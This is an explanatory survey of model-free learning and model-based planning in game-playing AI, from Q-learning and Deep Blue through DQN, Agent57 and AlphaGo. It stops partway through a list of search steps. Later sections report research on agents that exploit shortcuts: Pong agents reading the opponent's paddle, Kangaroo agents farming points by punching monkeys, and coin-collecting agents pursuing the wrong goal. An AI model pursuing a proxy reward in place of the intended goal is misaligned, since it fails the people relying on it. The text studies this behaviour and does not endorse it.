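# Model-free learning and model-based planning in game-playing AI, and what they show about how systems acquire competence

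## Learning from experience and planning with a model: the basic ideas

Game-playing AI is the study of programs that play games such as chess, Go, poker and video games. Researchers have used games as test problems since the 1950s because a game has fixed rules, a clear score and human experts to measure a program against. A program can get good at a game in two broad ways. It can play many times and keep track of which moves tended to work well, or it can use a description of how the game works to calculate what its moves would lead to. Researchers call the first model-free learning and the second model-based planning.

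The strongest programs have often combined learning and planning. One example is DeepMind's AlphaGo, which beat the Go professional Lee Sedol by four games to one in 2016. *Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2020), a textbook, sorts the methods behind that kind of result into heuristic planning, adaptive sampling, deep reinforcement learning and self-play. The balance between learning and planning has shifted several times over seventy years. It matters for more than playing strength, since the way a program acquires its skill may affect how well people can understand the program and how well the skill carries over if the game changes.

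### A game with three positions

Reinforcement learning is the study of how a program can use rewards to learn what to do. The program that acts is the agent, and everything it acts on, including any opponent, is its environment. A game with three positions, A, B and C, is enough to introduce the other terms. The agent starts at A and moves left to B or right to C, and neither move earns a reward. At B and C the only move is to leave, which ends the game and earns the agent 4 points from B or 2 points from C.

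A *state* is the situation the agent is in, described fully enough to determine what can happen next. In this game the states are A, B and C. In chess a state is the arrangement of the pieces plus a few facts such as whose turn it is. An *action* is a move the agent can make in a state, and a *reward* is the number the environment returns after an action, here 0, 2 or 4. A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. "Always go left" and "go left nine times in ten" are both policies for A.

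The *value* of a state is the total reward the agent can expect from there to the end of the game if it follows a particular policy. For an agent that always goes left, A has a value of 4 even though no move from A gives any reward. Learning to play is difficult mostly because of this gap between reward and value. In chess, the winning move may come forty moves before the win, and the agent has to work out which of its moves contributed to the win. It often helps to assign values to actions as well. The value of an action is usually written Q(s, a), the total reward to expect after taking action a in state s.

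### Learning values by playing

Q-learning, which Christopher Watkins introduced in 1989, is a standard model-free method. In its simplest form the agent keeps a table with one number for each pair of state and action, and it adjusts one number after every move:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Here s is the state the agent was in, a is the action it took, r is the reward it received, and s′ is the state it landed in. The term max Q(s′, a′) is the highest number in the table among all the actions a′ available in s′, or zero if the game is over. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less than immediate ones; the three-position game has no discounting, so γ is 1. The square brackets contain the difference between what the move now appears to be worth and what the table held before. The learning rate α sets how much of that difference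 the agent adds to the old number. With α at 0.5, it adds half the difference.

Suppose every entry in the table starts at 0 and the agent goes left. When it arrives at B, the entry for leaving B is still 0, so the entry for "left at A" stays at 0. Then it leaves B, receives 4, and the entry for leaving B rises to 2. On the second trip, "left at A" rises to 1 and "leave B" to 3. The third trip gives 2 and 3.5, the fourth gives 2.75 and 3.75, and both entries approach 4 with further trips. The reward's effect moves back one state per trip. An agent that repeated the same hundred-move path would therefore need a hundred games to give its first move any credit, which is one reason model-free methods tend to need so much play. The agent must also go right occasionally. Otherwise it would never find out that C yields 2, and in another game the neglected option might be the better one.

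This learning is model-free in the sense that the agent never predicts where a move will take it. It uses the next state s′ in its calculation only after the game has supplied it.

### Planning with a model

A *model*, in this field, is anything that predicts the next state and the reward from a state and an action. (Elsewhere in AI the word often means a trained neural network of any kind, and a good deal of confusion comes from that.) *Planning* is the use of a model to compute the consequences of actions before choosing one or before changing the policy. The simplest version looks one step ahead:

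Q(s, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) [ R(s, a, s′) + γ V(s′) ]

Here P(s′ | s, a) is the model's probability that action a in state s leads to state s′, and R(s, a, s′) is the reward the model predicts for that transition. V(s′) is the value of the state reached, and γ is the discount factor as before. For each action, the agent weights the result of each possible next state by its probability, adds up the weighted results (Σ), and then takes the action with the highest total. In the three-position game, each action leads to only one possible next state, so each sum has a single term, 0 + 4 for left and 0 + 2 for right.

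V(s′) may come from a table, a trained network or the same calculation applied one step further on. Repeating the calculation lets the planner look ahead to any depth, and planning that compares several possible lines of play in this way is called *search*. A model can also generate sample outcomes instead of listing every outcome with its probability. For a game with dice, a program that simulates the rolls is often enough, and the planner can average over many of them.

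### When a payoff changes

Suppose two agents have learned to go left, one by Q-learning and the other by planning with a model. The payoff for leaving B then drops from 4 to 0. The experimenter places both agents at B, without letting them travel there from A, and has them leave repeatedly until they have learned the new payoff. With a learning rate of 0.5, the Q-learner's entry for leaving B halves each time and is below 0.01 after ten exits, so we can treat it as 0. Then both agents go back to A.

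| Moment | Q-learner's values at A | Q-learner's move | Planner's values at A | Planner's move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the change | left 4, right 2 | left | left 4, right 2 | left |
| Back at A, after learning at B | left 4, right 2 | left | left 0, right 2 | right |
| After one more trip left | left 2, right 2 | tie | left 0, right 2 | right |
| After a second trip left | left 1, right 2 | right | left 0, right 2 | right |

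The planner recomputes its values at A, finds 0 for left and 2 for right, and switches to right at once. The Q-learner's entry for "left at A" is still 4, because the agent has not made that move since the change. Going left once lowers it to 4 + 0.5 × (0 − 4) = 2, which ties with the entry for right. If the agent breaks the tie by going left again, the entry falls to 1, and the agent goes right from then on.

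Both agents had learned that B was bad, but the Q-learner's table did not record that going left leads to B, so the agent could connect the two entries only by making the trip. A higher learning rate reduces the number of trips needed, from seven at α = 0.1 to one at α = 1. But at α = 1, in a game that involves chance, one unlucky result would erase everything learned before.

The planner's flexibility requires more computation. *Plans, Habits, and Theory of Mind*, a psychology paper, describes the same tradeoff: an agent with stored values only has to look them up, while planning takes a lot of computation but can adapt quickly. The computation is trivial with three positions, but in chess or Go it is the main constraint on the design of the whole program.

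### Rats, maps and habits

Psychologists ran tests like this on rats long before anyone ran them on programs. In an experiment Blodgett published in 1929, one group of rats explored a maze with no food in it, while a control group found food at the end from the first trial. The unrewarded rats seemed to learn little until food appeared, but then they quickly caught up with the controls, as if they had been learning the layout all along. Edward Tolman, the psychologist most closely associated with such "latent learning", argued in 1948 that the animals had formed a cognitive map, which they could use when they had a reason to.

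In 1981 Adams and Dickinson ran an experiment that resembled the three-position game even more closely. They trained rats to press a lever for sugar pellets. Then they removed the lever, gave the rats free pellets, and made some of them ill afterwards until they refused the pellets. When the lever returned, no longer delivering pellets, these rats pressed it less than the others from the start, although they had never pressed it and then felt sick. In 1982 Adams compared rats that had made 100 rewarded presses with rats that had made 500. Putting the rats off the pellets sharply reduced pressing in the less practised group but had little effect on the other. Long practice had apparently turned pressing from a choice into a habit. Most researchers accept the planning explanation of these results, though some psychologists dispute it.

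In computing, Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto, two founders of modern reinforcement learning, gave the distinction its standard form. Model-based methods rely mainly on planning, and model-free methods rely mainly on learning. In their account, both have the same basic task of estimating values by looking ahead to later events, which planning takes from a model and learning takes from real experience. Sutton and Barto thought people had exaggerated the contrast.

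Daw, Niv and Dayan joined the two literatures in 2005 by proposing that animals run both kinds of process and act on whichever is more trustworthy at the time. *Goals and Habits in the Brain* explains why habits would emerge under such a scheme. Planning is limited by the difficulty of the calculation and stored values by slow learning, but only the second limit eases with experience. Later evidence makes the division look less clear. Using a multistep decision task, Daw, Gershman and colleagues (2011), in *Model-based influences on humans' choices and striatal prediction errors*, found both influences in people's choices and in a brain signal that they had expected to be purely model-free. Lei and Solway (2022), in *Conflict and competition between model-based and model-free control*, still described it as unclear how the two systems interact to produce one decision.

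### Three questions behind one pair of labels

Discussions of game-playing programs often conflate separate questions, including whether the system uses a model of its environment and, if so, where the model came from. The designers may supply the model, for example by programming in the rules of chess; this is a *given model*. Or the system may train a predictor on its own experience; this is a *learned model*, also known as a world model. In their survey *World Models*, Zidan, Pan and colleagues (2026) note that reinforcement learning researchers often use "world model" narrowly, for a learned function that predicts the next state together with one that predicts the reward, while other researchers apply it to almost any general-purpose simulator.

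Planning can serve two purposes. *Decision-time planning* chooses the current move. The agent reaches a state, calculates, acts, and usually discards the calculation. *Background planning* improves the policy or the values for later use. For instance, an agent with a model could use idle time at A to simulate two trips to the left and apply the Q-learning update to each. Its entry for left would drop from 4 to 2 and then to 1, and when it had to move, it would look up the numbers and go right. A chess program with minutes for each move has time to plan on the spot, but a program that has to react within a fraction of a second does better to plan beforehand.

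A system can combine learning and planning in different ways. Dyna, which Sutton described in 1990, learns a model as it acts, and it uses that model to plan in the background. DeepMind's MuZero searches using a model that it has learned.

| System | Model of the environment | What planning is for |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | none | no planning |
| Classical chess program | given (the rules) | choosing the present move |
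| Dyna | learned | improving values for later |
| AlphaZero | given (the rules) | both |
| MuZero | learned | both |

The line between using a model and not using one can blur. Many Q-learning programs store past moves in memory and repeat the update on them, a technique known as experience replay. In *CMPUT 628 Deep RL*, his 2025 university lecture slides, Machado points out that this makes the benefit of background planning harder to see. In the three-position game, for example, if the Q-learner had stored the fact that it once went left from A, received 0 and arrived at B, two replays of that memory would have corrected its entry without another trip. A stored memory of a move is a small piece of a model. However, a learned model can at least guess the result of a move the agent has never made, which replay cannot supply.

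### Why AlphaZero gets both labels

AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo, learned several board games by *self-play*, which means training on games it played against itself. Self-play gives a learner an unlimited supply of games and an opponent that improves as it does. The rules of Go determine which position follows from a move but not how the other player will reply. A program trained by self-play handles this by in effect treating its opponent as another copy of itself.

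People have classed AlphaZero as both model-free and model-based, and each label is right under one common definition. Under the first, an algorithm is model-free if it does not *estimate* the environment's transitions and rewards from data. AlphaZero has no need to estimate them because its designers gave it the rules, and superhuman Go accordingly appears in lists of what model-free learning has achieved. Under the second, an algorithm is model-based if it *uses* a model to look ahead, which AlphaZero does at every move. Machado puts "model-based" in quotation marks when he applies it to AlphaGo, and stresses that AlphaZero still relies on a given model for its search. It is safer to say that AlphaZero has a given model, plans both to act and to learn, and learns to judge positions from self-play.

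"Model-free" describes a training method in which no environment model supplies predictions. The term does not specify what the trained network computes. A large network trained only on rewards might have learned a great many separate rules of thumb, or it might have developed an internal procedure for working out consequences. The only way to find out which is to examine the network.

### Errors that grow with each step

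Apart from the computation it requires, the main reason to do without planning is that it needs an accurate model, and small mistakes accumulate. To look fifty moves ahead, a planner uses each of the model's predictions as the starting point for the next. Suppose that a learned model predicts each step correctly 99 times in 100, that its mistakes are independent, and that it never recovers from one. The chance that a simulated line of play is still correct after 50 steps is 0.99^50, or about 61 per cent. After 100 steps it is about 37 per cent. The real figure can be worse, because a wrong prediction may describe a situation absent from the training data, where the model's next prediction is even less reliable. It can also be better, if the mistakes concern details that don't affect the score.

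This is called *compounding model error*, and Zidan and colleagues still list it among the persistent challenges for world models in 2026. It does not arise when the system is given an exact model, such as the rules of chess. This is a large part of why deep search worked in board games decades before it worked with learned models.

Planning can also make a flawed model do more damage than its average accuracy would suggest. A planner picks the action with the highest predicted return, so it tends to pick actions that the model overrates. Acting on these overestimates usually exposes them. If the model predicts 5 points for leaving C, the planner goes right, collects 2 and corrects the estimate. Underestimates can last indefinitely. If leaving C began to yield 10 points while the model still predicted 2, the planner would keep going left for 4 points, and more planning with the same model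 would not change that choice. The planner responded quickly in the earlier example because somebody had placed it at B and shown it the new reward.

Designers can limit the harm from model errors in several ways. They can keep the look-ahead short and use a value function to estimate the outcome from there. They can also have the agent plan afresh after every real move, so that errors don't carry over from one decision to the next, which Machado counts as an advantage of planning at decision time. He also suggests that many systems struggle because they try to predict everything about the next state, when a model only needs to predict what matters for choosing well. Where an accurate model is too hard to build, a model-free method may do better.

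### Opacity and generality

*Opacity* is one of two properties of learned competence that come up when people compare these methods. It is the degree to which people cannot tell from a system's parts why it acts as it does or where it will fail. Anyone can predict from the Q-learner's table that it will go left at A, but the 4 in that entry doesn't explain why. The planner's model does, because it shows that going left leads to B and that B gives a reward. Planners can also be opaque, though. A learned model may be a network with millions of weights, and a person cannot follow a search through millions of positions even if each step is plain.

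If someone examines a system's parts and correctly predicts what it will do in an untried situation, that is evidence of low opacity. The evidence is stronger if they then alter one part and the behaviour changes as predicted. A plausible explanation given afterwards is weak evidence. The clearest sign of high opacity is a serious weakness that experts with full access to the system missed when they studied it, and that was found only later.

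*Generality* is how far competence holds when the situation, the goal or the game changes. To measure it, an experimenter changes one thing, such as a payoff, the position of a wall or the object of the game, and compares the scores before and after. The experimenter also has to report the amount of retraining. In the three-position game, for example, both agents ended up going right, but the Q-learner needed two more trips from A and the planner needed none.

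A training method can be general even if the systems it produces are not. A method that masters chess, then starts from nothing and masters Go, is general, but the network it produced for chess may be useless at Go. To test whether the trained system is general, an experimenter has to run it unchanged on a different game.

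## From Deep Blue to Atari: searching given rules, then learning values from play (1959–2020)

Arthur Samuel, an engineer at IBM, wrote one of the first programs that both planned and learned, a checkers player he described in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1959). Samuel supplied the rules, and the program used them to look a few moves ahead. It scored each position at the end of the look-ahead and worked backwards, taking the highest score at its own turns and assuming the opponent would take the lowest. Chess programs relied on this procedure, called *minimax*, for decades.

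The program scored a position by adding up 16 features, such as control of the centre, each multiplied by a weight. It chose these features from a list of 38 that Samuel had written, and set most of the weights itself. It compared the score it gave a position without searching ahead with the score it got by searching ahead. If the search gave a higher score, the program adjusted its weights so that the score without search would be higher next time.

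This procedure did not use the outcomes of games, so a program that scored every position at zero would have matched its own search results perfectly and still played terribly. Samuel guarded against this by fixing the weight on having more pieces, which he knew to be a good sign in checkers. He reported that after 8 to 10 hours of machine time, a program of this kind could play better than the person who wrote it. He could also print the features and their weights at any point to see which features the program relied on.

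### Deep Blue

Chess programs mostly kept Samuel's search and dropped his learning. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov by 3½ points to 2½ in 1997, took that approach as far as the hardware of the time allowed. Campbell, Hoane and Hsu (2002), in *Deep Blue*, report that it searched an average of 126 million positions per second during the match. In a three-minute search it examined every line of play to a depth of about 12 single moves and followed forcing lines much further.

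A chess position offers about 35 legal moves, so looking 12 moves ahead would mean examining 35^12 positions, or about 3 × 10^18. At Deep Blue's speed that would take centuries. Chess programs avoid most of this work with *alpha–beta pruning*. Suppose a program has found one move that guarantees it a score of +1. If it then finds that the opponent could answer a second move with a reply that leaves the program at −3, it can drop the second move without looking at the other replies, because that reply already makes the move worse than the first. If the program examines the best moves first, pruning cuts the total to about 2 × 35^6, or 4 billion positions. Deep Blue could examine about 23 billion in three minutes.

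Deep Blue scored the position at the end of each line using about 8,000 features, which its designers built into custom chips. They set most of the weights by hand, with advice from grandmasters. They also supplied a book of openings and a database of solved endgames.

People could inspect much of how Deep Blue worked. Each feature it evaluated had a meaning, such as a rook on an open file, and the team could look up how much that feature counted. They could also print the predicted line of play. But the reason the program chose one quiet move over another might lie in a difference spread across billions of positions, too many for anyone to check by eye. Even someone who knew what every part did could not predict the move without running the program. In the second game, Kasparov found one move so unlike a computer's that he suspected human help and asked for the machine's logs.

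Deep Blue's competence was also narrow by construction. Its chips evaluated chess positions, and almost nothing in them would have helped it play checkers.

### TD-Gammon

This kind of search worked poorly for backgammon. Two dice can produce 21 different rolls, and a player often has about 20 possible moves for each, so every turn of look-ahead multiplies the number of positions by several hundred. Gerald Tesauro, also at IBM, relied mostly on learned judgement instead and described the result in *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon* (1995).

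TD-Gammon was a neural network that took a backgammon position as input and estimated the chances of each result. It began with random weights and played both sides of every game. After each move it changed its weights by this rule:

w ← w + α (Yₜ₊₁ − Yₜ) Σ λ^(t−k) ∇Yₖ

Yₜ is the network's estimate at move t, and Yₜ₊₁ is its estimate one move later. If the estimated chance of winning rises from 0.60 to 0.70, the earlier estimate was probably too low, and the rule corrects it by a fraction α of the difference. ∇Yₖ gives the direction to change each weight to raise the estimate made at move k. The sum covers every move so far, and λ, a number between 0 and 1, makes older estimates change less. At the end of the game, the actual result replaces Yₜ₊₁, which ties all the estimates to who won. Samuel's rule did not do this.

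The difference in the brackets resembles the one in Q-learning, but TD-Gammon learned values for positions rather than actions, so it needed the rules of backgammon to work out which position each move would produce. It chose moves by combining values from model-free learning with a short look-ahead in a given model.

The first version of TD-Gammon took only the raw board position as input and trained on 300,000 games against itself. It played about as well as the best earlier backgammon programs, including one Tesauro had trained on expert moves. Later versions used hand-designed features, trained on more games and looked further ahead.

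| Version | Self-play games | Look-ahead | Result against strong human players |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 300,000 | own move only | lost 13 points over 51 games |
| 2.0 | 800,000 | own move and the reply | lost 7 points over 38 games |
| 2.1 | 1,500,000 | own move and the reply | lost 1 point over 40 games |

For each of its promising moves, version 2.1 considered all 21 rolls the opponent might get, found the best reply to each, and averaged the results. This let it catch tactical mistakes that the network missed. The matches don't show how much of the improvement came from the search, because the later versions had also trained on more games.

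TD-Gammon changed how experts played. With some opening rolls, such as a 2 and a 1, most of them used to place a single piece where it could be attacked, hoping to build a strong point there. TD-Gammon rated moving a back piece more highly, and many professionals switched after using computers to play out both choices thousands of times and comparing the results. They could learn little by inspecting the network itself, because its weights had no names, unlike the features in Deep Blue's evaluation. The first version had about 8,000 weights, close to the number of those features.

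### Why chess and Go did not follow

For years, similar attempts in other games did much worse. In the mid-1990s, Sebastian Thrun's NeuroChess learned to evaluate chess positions but won only a small share of its games against the free program GNU Chess.

The dice are part of the explanation. A program that always plays the move it rates highest can repeat the same few games, but in backgammon the dice keep producing new positions. They also make values change gradually, so a slightly worse position usually means a slightly lower chance of winning, because either side may still roll well. Pieces also move in one direction, so even random players eventually finish a game and produce a result to learn from.

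In chess, moving one pawn by one square can turn a win into a loss. Such sharp differences are hard for a network to learn, and a short look-ahead may not reach the tactic that decides the game. In 1998, Baxter, Tridgell and Weaver got better results with KnightCap, a program that applied the update to the position at the end of its search instead of the one on the board. Its rating on an internet chess server rose from about 1650 to 2150 in some 300 games. But KnightCap started with sensible values for the pieces and learned by playing people. In practice, learning from scratch through self-play alone remained limited to backgammon. Go also had too many possible moves for deep search, and nobody had written a good evaluation function by hand.

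### DQN: from pixels to action values

Atari video games posed a different problem because researchers usually gave a program only the screen, the score and the joystick, with no description of the rules. Programs could play the games through an emulator called the Arcade Learning Environment. In 2013 Volodymyr Mnih and colleagues at DeepMind published *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, which introduced the Deep Q-Network (DQN) and tested it on seven games. *Human-level Control through Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2015) extended it to 49.

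DQN is Q-learning with a neural network in place of the table. A table would need a row for every possible screen, and the agent would almost never see the same screen twice. DQN shrinks each screen to a grey image of 84 by 84 pixels and gives the network the last four together, since a single image doesn't show which way a ball is moving. The network has three layers that detect visual patterns and one that combines them. It outputs an estimate of Q(s, a) for each joystick action. The agent usually takes the action with the highest estimate, but during training it sometimes moves at random.

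DQN learns by experience replay, from a *replay memory* of its latest million moves. At each update, the agent draws 32 of them at random and adjusts the weights θ to reduce the loss:

L(θ) = average of [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′; θ⁻) − Q(s, a; θ) ]²

The bracket contains the same difference as in the table version. Squaring it makes errors in both directions count, and training adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the average. The symbol θ⁻ stands for an older copy of the weights, the *target network*, which the agent refreshes only every 10,000 updates.

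Both additions deal with instability. Consecutive screens are nearly identical, so a network trained on them in order would keep adjusting to its latest few seconds of play. Shaheen, Badr and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning in Strategy-Based and Atari Games*, explain that random draws from memory break this correlation. The target network is needed because, unlike a change to one entry in a table, each update to a network affects many estimates at once, including the one the agent is using as its target. Keeping the target fixed for a while stops it from shifting with every update.

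Mnih and colleagues removed each addition to measure its contribution. In shorter training runs on Breakout, where the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks, the full system scored 317. It scored 241 without the target network, 10 without replay, and 3 without either.

DQN trained on 200 million screen frames per game, or about 38 days of play. It beat the best earlier learning methods on 43 of the 49 games. On 29, it reached more than 75 per cent of the score of a professional games tester who had practised for about two hours. The team used the same network design and settings throughout, but trained a new network for every game. In *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era*, Luo, Li and colleagues (2026) count DQN among the specialists because only its training method was general.

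### Montezuma's Revenge and Agent57

DQN scored zero on Montezuma's Revenge. The player has to climb down a ladder, cross a room, avoid a skull and reach a key before earning any points, and most mistakes on the way are fatal. An agent that explores by occasionally moving at random almost never reaches the key. Without a reward, every target in the loss stays close to zero and the network has nothing to learn from.

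Later systems improved on DQN, partly through better use of the replay memory and larger-scale training. R2D2, which Kapturowski and colleagues at DeepMind published in 2019, gave the network a memory of earlier screens and had 256 copies of the agent play in parallel. After about 10 billion frames, it beat the human reference score on 52 of 57 games, but not on Montezuma's Revenge.

In 2020 Badia and colleagues published *Agent57*, the first system to pass the human reference on all 57 Atari games. The agent gets an extra reward for reaching situations unlike those it has already seen, both in the current game and over its whole training. In Montezuma's Revenge, this gives it a reason to cross the room before it finds the key. The agent trains a family of policies. Those with the largest novelty reward give little weight to distant rewards, while those trained only on points give them much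 more. A separate learning rule picks which policy plays the next game. Agent57 scored about 9,300 on Montezuma's Revenge, twice the human reference.

Agent57 needed nearly 80 billion frames to pass the last human score. At 60 frames a second, that is more than 40 years of continuous play in one game. Learning without a model had worked across the whole collection, but at a cost in experience that no person could match. (DeepMind's MuZero, which plans with a learned model, also reached very high average Atari scores around this time, and other researchers have worked on much smaller budgets of experience.)

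### Altered versions of Breakout

High scores show that an agent can play the game it trained on, but not what else it can do. In *Schema Networks*, Kansky, Silver and colleagues (2017) trained agents on Breakout and then tested them, without further training, on versions with a different layout. They compared A3C, a model-free method that trains a policy and a value function, with their own model-based planner.

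The planner learns small rules of cause and effect, called schemas. A schema might specify that if the ball is next to the paddle and moving down, it will move up at the next step. A schema applies only when all its conditions hold, and several schemas can predict the same event from different conditions. To plan, the system looks for the earliest reward it could reach and works backwards to the actions that would produce it.

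| Change to the game | A3C, image only | A3C, image and object labels | Schema Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paddle a few pixels higher | 0.6 | 11.1 | 41.4 |
| Wall in the middle of the screen | 9.6 | 8.0 | 35.2 |
| Bricks that reappear elsewhere when hit | 6.8 | 6.9 | 21.4 |
| Three balls to juggle, no bricks | −39.4 | −17.5 | −0.1 |

The planner did far better in every version. Moving the paddle a few pixels did not change how the ball bounced, so the planner's rules still applied and it only had to plan again.

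The table is weaker evidence about model-free learning than it appears, though. A3C trained for only 200,000 frames, a tiny fraction of DQN's experience, and Kansky and colleagues did not report its score on standard Breakout. Without that baseline, nobody can tell how much the changes lowered its score, and it may have been a weak player to begin with. The planner also relied on a separate system to pick out the objects, and it played a simplified game with no randomness.

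In another, fairer test, both methods trained until they stopped improving on a version in which some brick colours gained a point and others lost one. The experimenters then put the good bricks on one side and the bad ones on the other. The planner averaged 5.8 points and the better A3C agent 1.6, a smaller lead than in the earlier comparison, and scores varied widely for both.

### Simplified Atari games

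Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, ran a larger test on fully trained agents. Their tool, HackAtari, alters a game by overwriting values in the emulated console's memory as it runs. They chose changes that should make a game no harder, so that added difficulty couldn't explain why an agent did worse.

They tested six model-free methods on 32 altered versions of 17 games, without retraining. The methods included DQN; PPO, which trains a policy; and IMPALA, a large-scale method that used a bigger network. For comparison, they analysed the play of 128 people on one altered version of each of 15 games. Each person practised the original for 10 to 15 minutes, played it for another 15, and then played the altered version for 15.

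| Change to the game | DQN | PPO | IMPALA | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong: opponent stands still after hitting the ball | 19 → −15 | 18 → −15 | 9 → 6 | −15 → −12 |
| Breakout: paddle and ball turn red | 123 → 4 | 391 → 4 | 303 → 76 | 8 → 10 |
| Space Invaders: shields move 3 pixels | 4,173 → 475 | 1,406 → 1,158 | 11,514 → 8,252 | 238 → 287 |
| Kangaroo: no enemies | 9,669 → 19 | 13,525 → 0 | 6,244 → 0 | 460 → 2,431 |
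| Ms. Pac-Man: a different maze | 4,232 → 602 | 7,225 → 357 | 3,652 → 631 | 997 → 674 |

People improved on 13 of the 15 games. IMPALA, the most robust of the six methods, lost more than half its performance on 10.

To compare the changes, Blüml and colleagues subtract a random player's score from each result and compute the percentage change. A random player gets about −21 in Pong, so DQN fell from about 40 points above random to 6, a drop of 86 per cent. People rose from about 5 points above random to 8, a gain of 55 per cent. People were poor Pong players both times, and on the altered game they finished only 3 points ahead of DQN. The study is evidence that people's modest skill carried over to the altered game, but it doesn't show that people play these games better than the agents.

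The human figures also reflect some extra practice. The participants all played the altered version last, with a bonus for a good score, and could keep learning during those 15 minutes, while the agents' weights stayed fixed. A comparison group that kept playing the original would have shown how much of the gain came from practice.

Even so, practice can't explain why the agents got worse. The cause is particularly clear in Pong. In the original game, the opponent's paddle follows the ball up and down, so an agent can judge the ball's height from the paddle's position. Delfosse and colleagues had found in 2024 that agents do this. When the opponent stops following the ball, the agent misjudges the height and misses. Tools that highlight the parts of the screen affecting an agent's choice had marked the ball and both paddles, which looks like sensible play, so researchers found the shortcut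 only by changing the game.

In Kangaroo, the player is a mother kangaroo who has to climb to her joey, but she can also score by punching monkeys, and the agents had learned to concentrate on that. Removing the enemies made the climb safe but took away the agents' main source of points. The reward alone gave them no reason to treat the rescue as the purpose of the game, though people could see from the screen that it was.

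### A missing model or a single fixed game

One possible explanation for all of this is the lack of a model. Kansky and colleagues' planner, unlike the model-free agents, adapted to new layouts. In *Better Decisions through the Right Causal World Model*, Dillies, Delfosse and colleagues (2025) argue for this explanation in the case of Pong. An agent could still return the ball when the opponent stands still if it knew that the ball's motion, not the opponent's paddle, determines where the ball will arrive.

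But several of the failures have little to do with planning. If a network can't detect a red ball, a planner that depends on that network can't locate the ball either. Blüml and colleagues tested model-free agents that received a list or map of the objects on screen instead of raw pixels. Changes of colour hardly affected these agents, but they still failed on most changes to the gameplay. IMPALA, which is also model-free, kept most of its Pong score, so model-free training doesn't always produce the shortcut.

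A learned model could also pick up the same shortcut. If the opponent always follows the ball in the training data, a network can predict the next screen accurately while treating the opponent's position as a cause of where the ball goes. The model has to predict correctly what would happen if the opponent did not follow the ball, and ordinary play contains no examples of that.

There is evidence that learned models can be poor even when the agents trained with them play well. In *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong*, Lu, Xia and colleagues (2026) took five agents that had trained partly inside learned models of Pong, froze each model, and trained a new policy entirely inside it. DIAMOND had scored 19.7 in the real game, but the new policy trained in its model scored −9.6. For STORM, the scores were 18.7 and −21, the lowest possible. When an outside player controlled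 the paddle, the models made the ball vanish or reverse direction for no reason.

Lu and colleagues suggest that the model may mainly supply extra practice close to what the agent is already doing, while fresh experience keeps correcting it. When they froze models partway through training, two of the five agents clearly got worse, so this is at most part of the explanation. They used one training run per agent. They repeated the comparison on 26 Atari games with four of the agents, and the new policies scored lower in at least 22 games for each agent. These games were all unaltered, and Blüml and colleagues tested no agent that had a learned model, so neither study shows whether such a model would have prevented the failures. However, a model that loses track of the ball in ordinary Pong is unlikely to cope with a new kind of opponent.

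Training on one fixed game explains more of the failures. If two things always occur together in training, an agent isn't rewarded for telling them apart, whatever method it uses. Cobbe and colleagues tested the effect of variety in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (2020), using 16 games that generate new levels. Their model-free agents did much better on unseen levels when trained on more levels, although in some games they needed as many as 10,000.

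Training on varied levels helps agents generalize only across the features that vary. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Langosco and colleagues trained model-free agents on thousands of levels of a game whose aim is to collect a coin, always placing the coin at the far right. When they moved the coin, the agents often ran past it to the end of the level. Placing it at random in a small share of the training levels made this much less common, without giving the agents a model.

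## AlphaGo to AlphaZero: search with known rules and learned judgement (2016–2018)

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a board of 19 by 19 points. A player captures a group of stones by surrounding it, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. Programmers could supply these rules exactly, as they could in chess, but Go programs played badly for decades. In *MoGo*, a presentation of a Go program of that name, Gelly, Wang and colleagues rated the strongest programs of 2006 at about 10 kyu, a middling amateur grade. A good amateur could let such a program place nine stones before the game began and still win.

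### Why chess methods failed in Go

Go was hard to search partly because it has so many possible moves. Gelly and colleagues count about 200 in a position, against about 40 in chess. A 12-move search with ideal pruning examines about 4 billion positions in chess, but would examine 2 × 200^6, or about 130 trillion, in Go. At Deep Blue's speed, that search would take 12 days for a single move, and a game of Go often lasts more than 200 moves.

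Evaluation was the harder problem. Deep Blue could stop a line of play after a dozen moves because counting the pieces gives a fair first guess at who is ahead. In Go all the stones are alike, and a player with more of them on the board may well be losing. The winner depends on which groups of stones will survive, and that can depend on a single stone on the far side of the board. An evaluation function therefore has to combine local detail with the whole position, and nobody managed to write one that did this well.

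In 2006 researchers found a way to do without an evaluation function. *Monte Carlo tree search* (MCTS) originally evaluated a position by playing it out to the end thousands of times, with more or less random moves, and recording how often each side won. It built a tree of future moves and ran more of its simulated games along the branches that had gone well so far. *Monte Carlo Tree Search in Go* (Couëtoux, Müller and Teytaud, 2013) notes that the method spread to other games, particularly those without a reliable evaluation function.

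The improvement was large, though people disagreed about how large. *The grand challenge of computer Go* (Gelly, Kocsis and colleagues, 2012) described programs at human-master level that were beginning to challenge top professionals, while Couëtoux and colleagues still rated them far below the best humans. Random games are a crude way to judge a position, because a group of stones that any competent player would save may be captured in half of them.

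DeepMind's AlphaGo replaced much of this guesswork with two neural networks, a policy network and a value network (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016, *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*). The policy network first learned to predict human experts' moves, then improved by reinforcement learning. The value network learned to predict who would win, using games the policy network had played against itself. During a game, AlphaGo searched mainly the moves the policy network rated as likely. It judged each new position by combining the value network's estimate with the result of one quick game played out to the end. This version beat the European champion Fan Hui 5–0 in October 2015, five months before a stronger one beat Lee Sedol.

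### One search, step by step

*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) introduced AlphaGo Zero, the next published version, which used a simpler search and merged the two networks into one. For any position, this network gives a probability for each move, called the *policy prior*, and a value v between −1 (a certain loss for the player to move) and +1 (a certain win).

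For each move in its tree, the search stores the prior P, the number of visits n, and the average value Q of the positions reached through that move. It repeats four steps.

1. *Selection.* Start from the position on the board and keep following the move with the highest score, by the rule below, until the path reaches a position that the search has not yet examined.
2. *Expansion.* Add an entry to the tree for each legal move in that position, with no visits yet.
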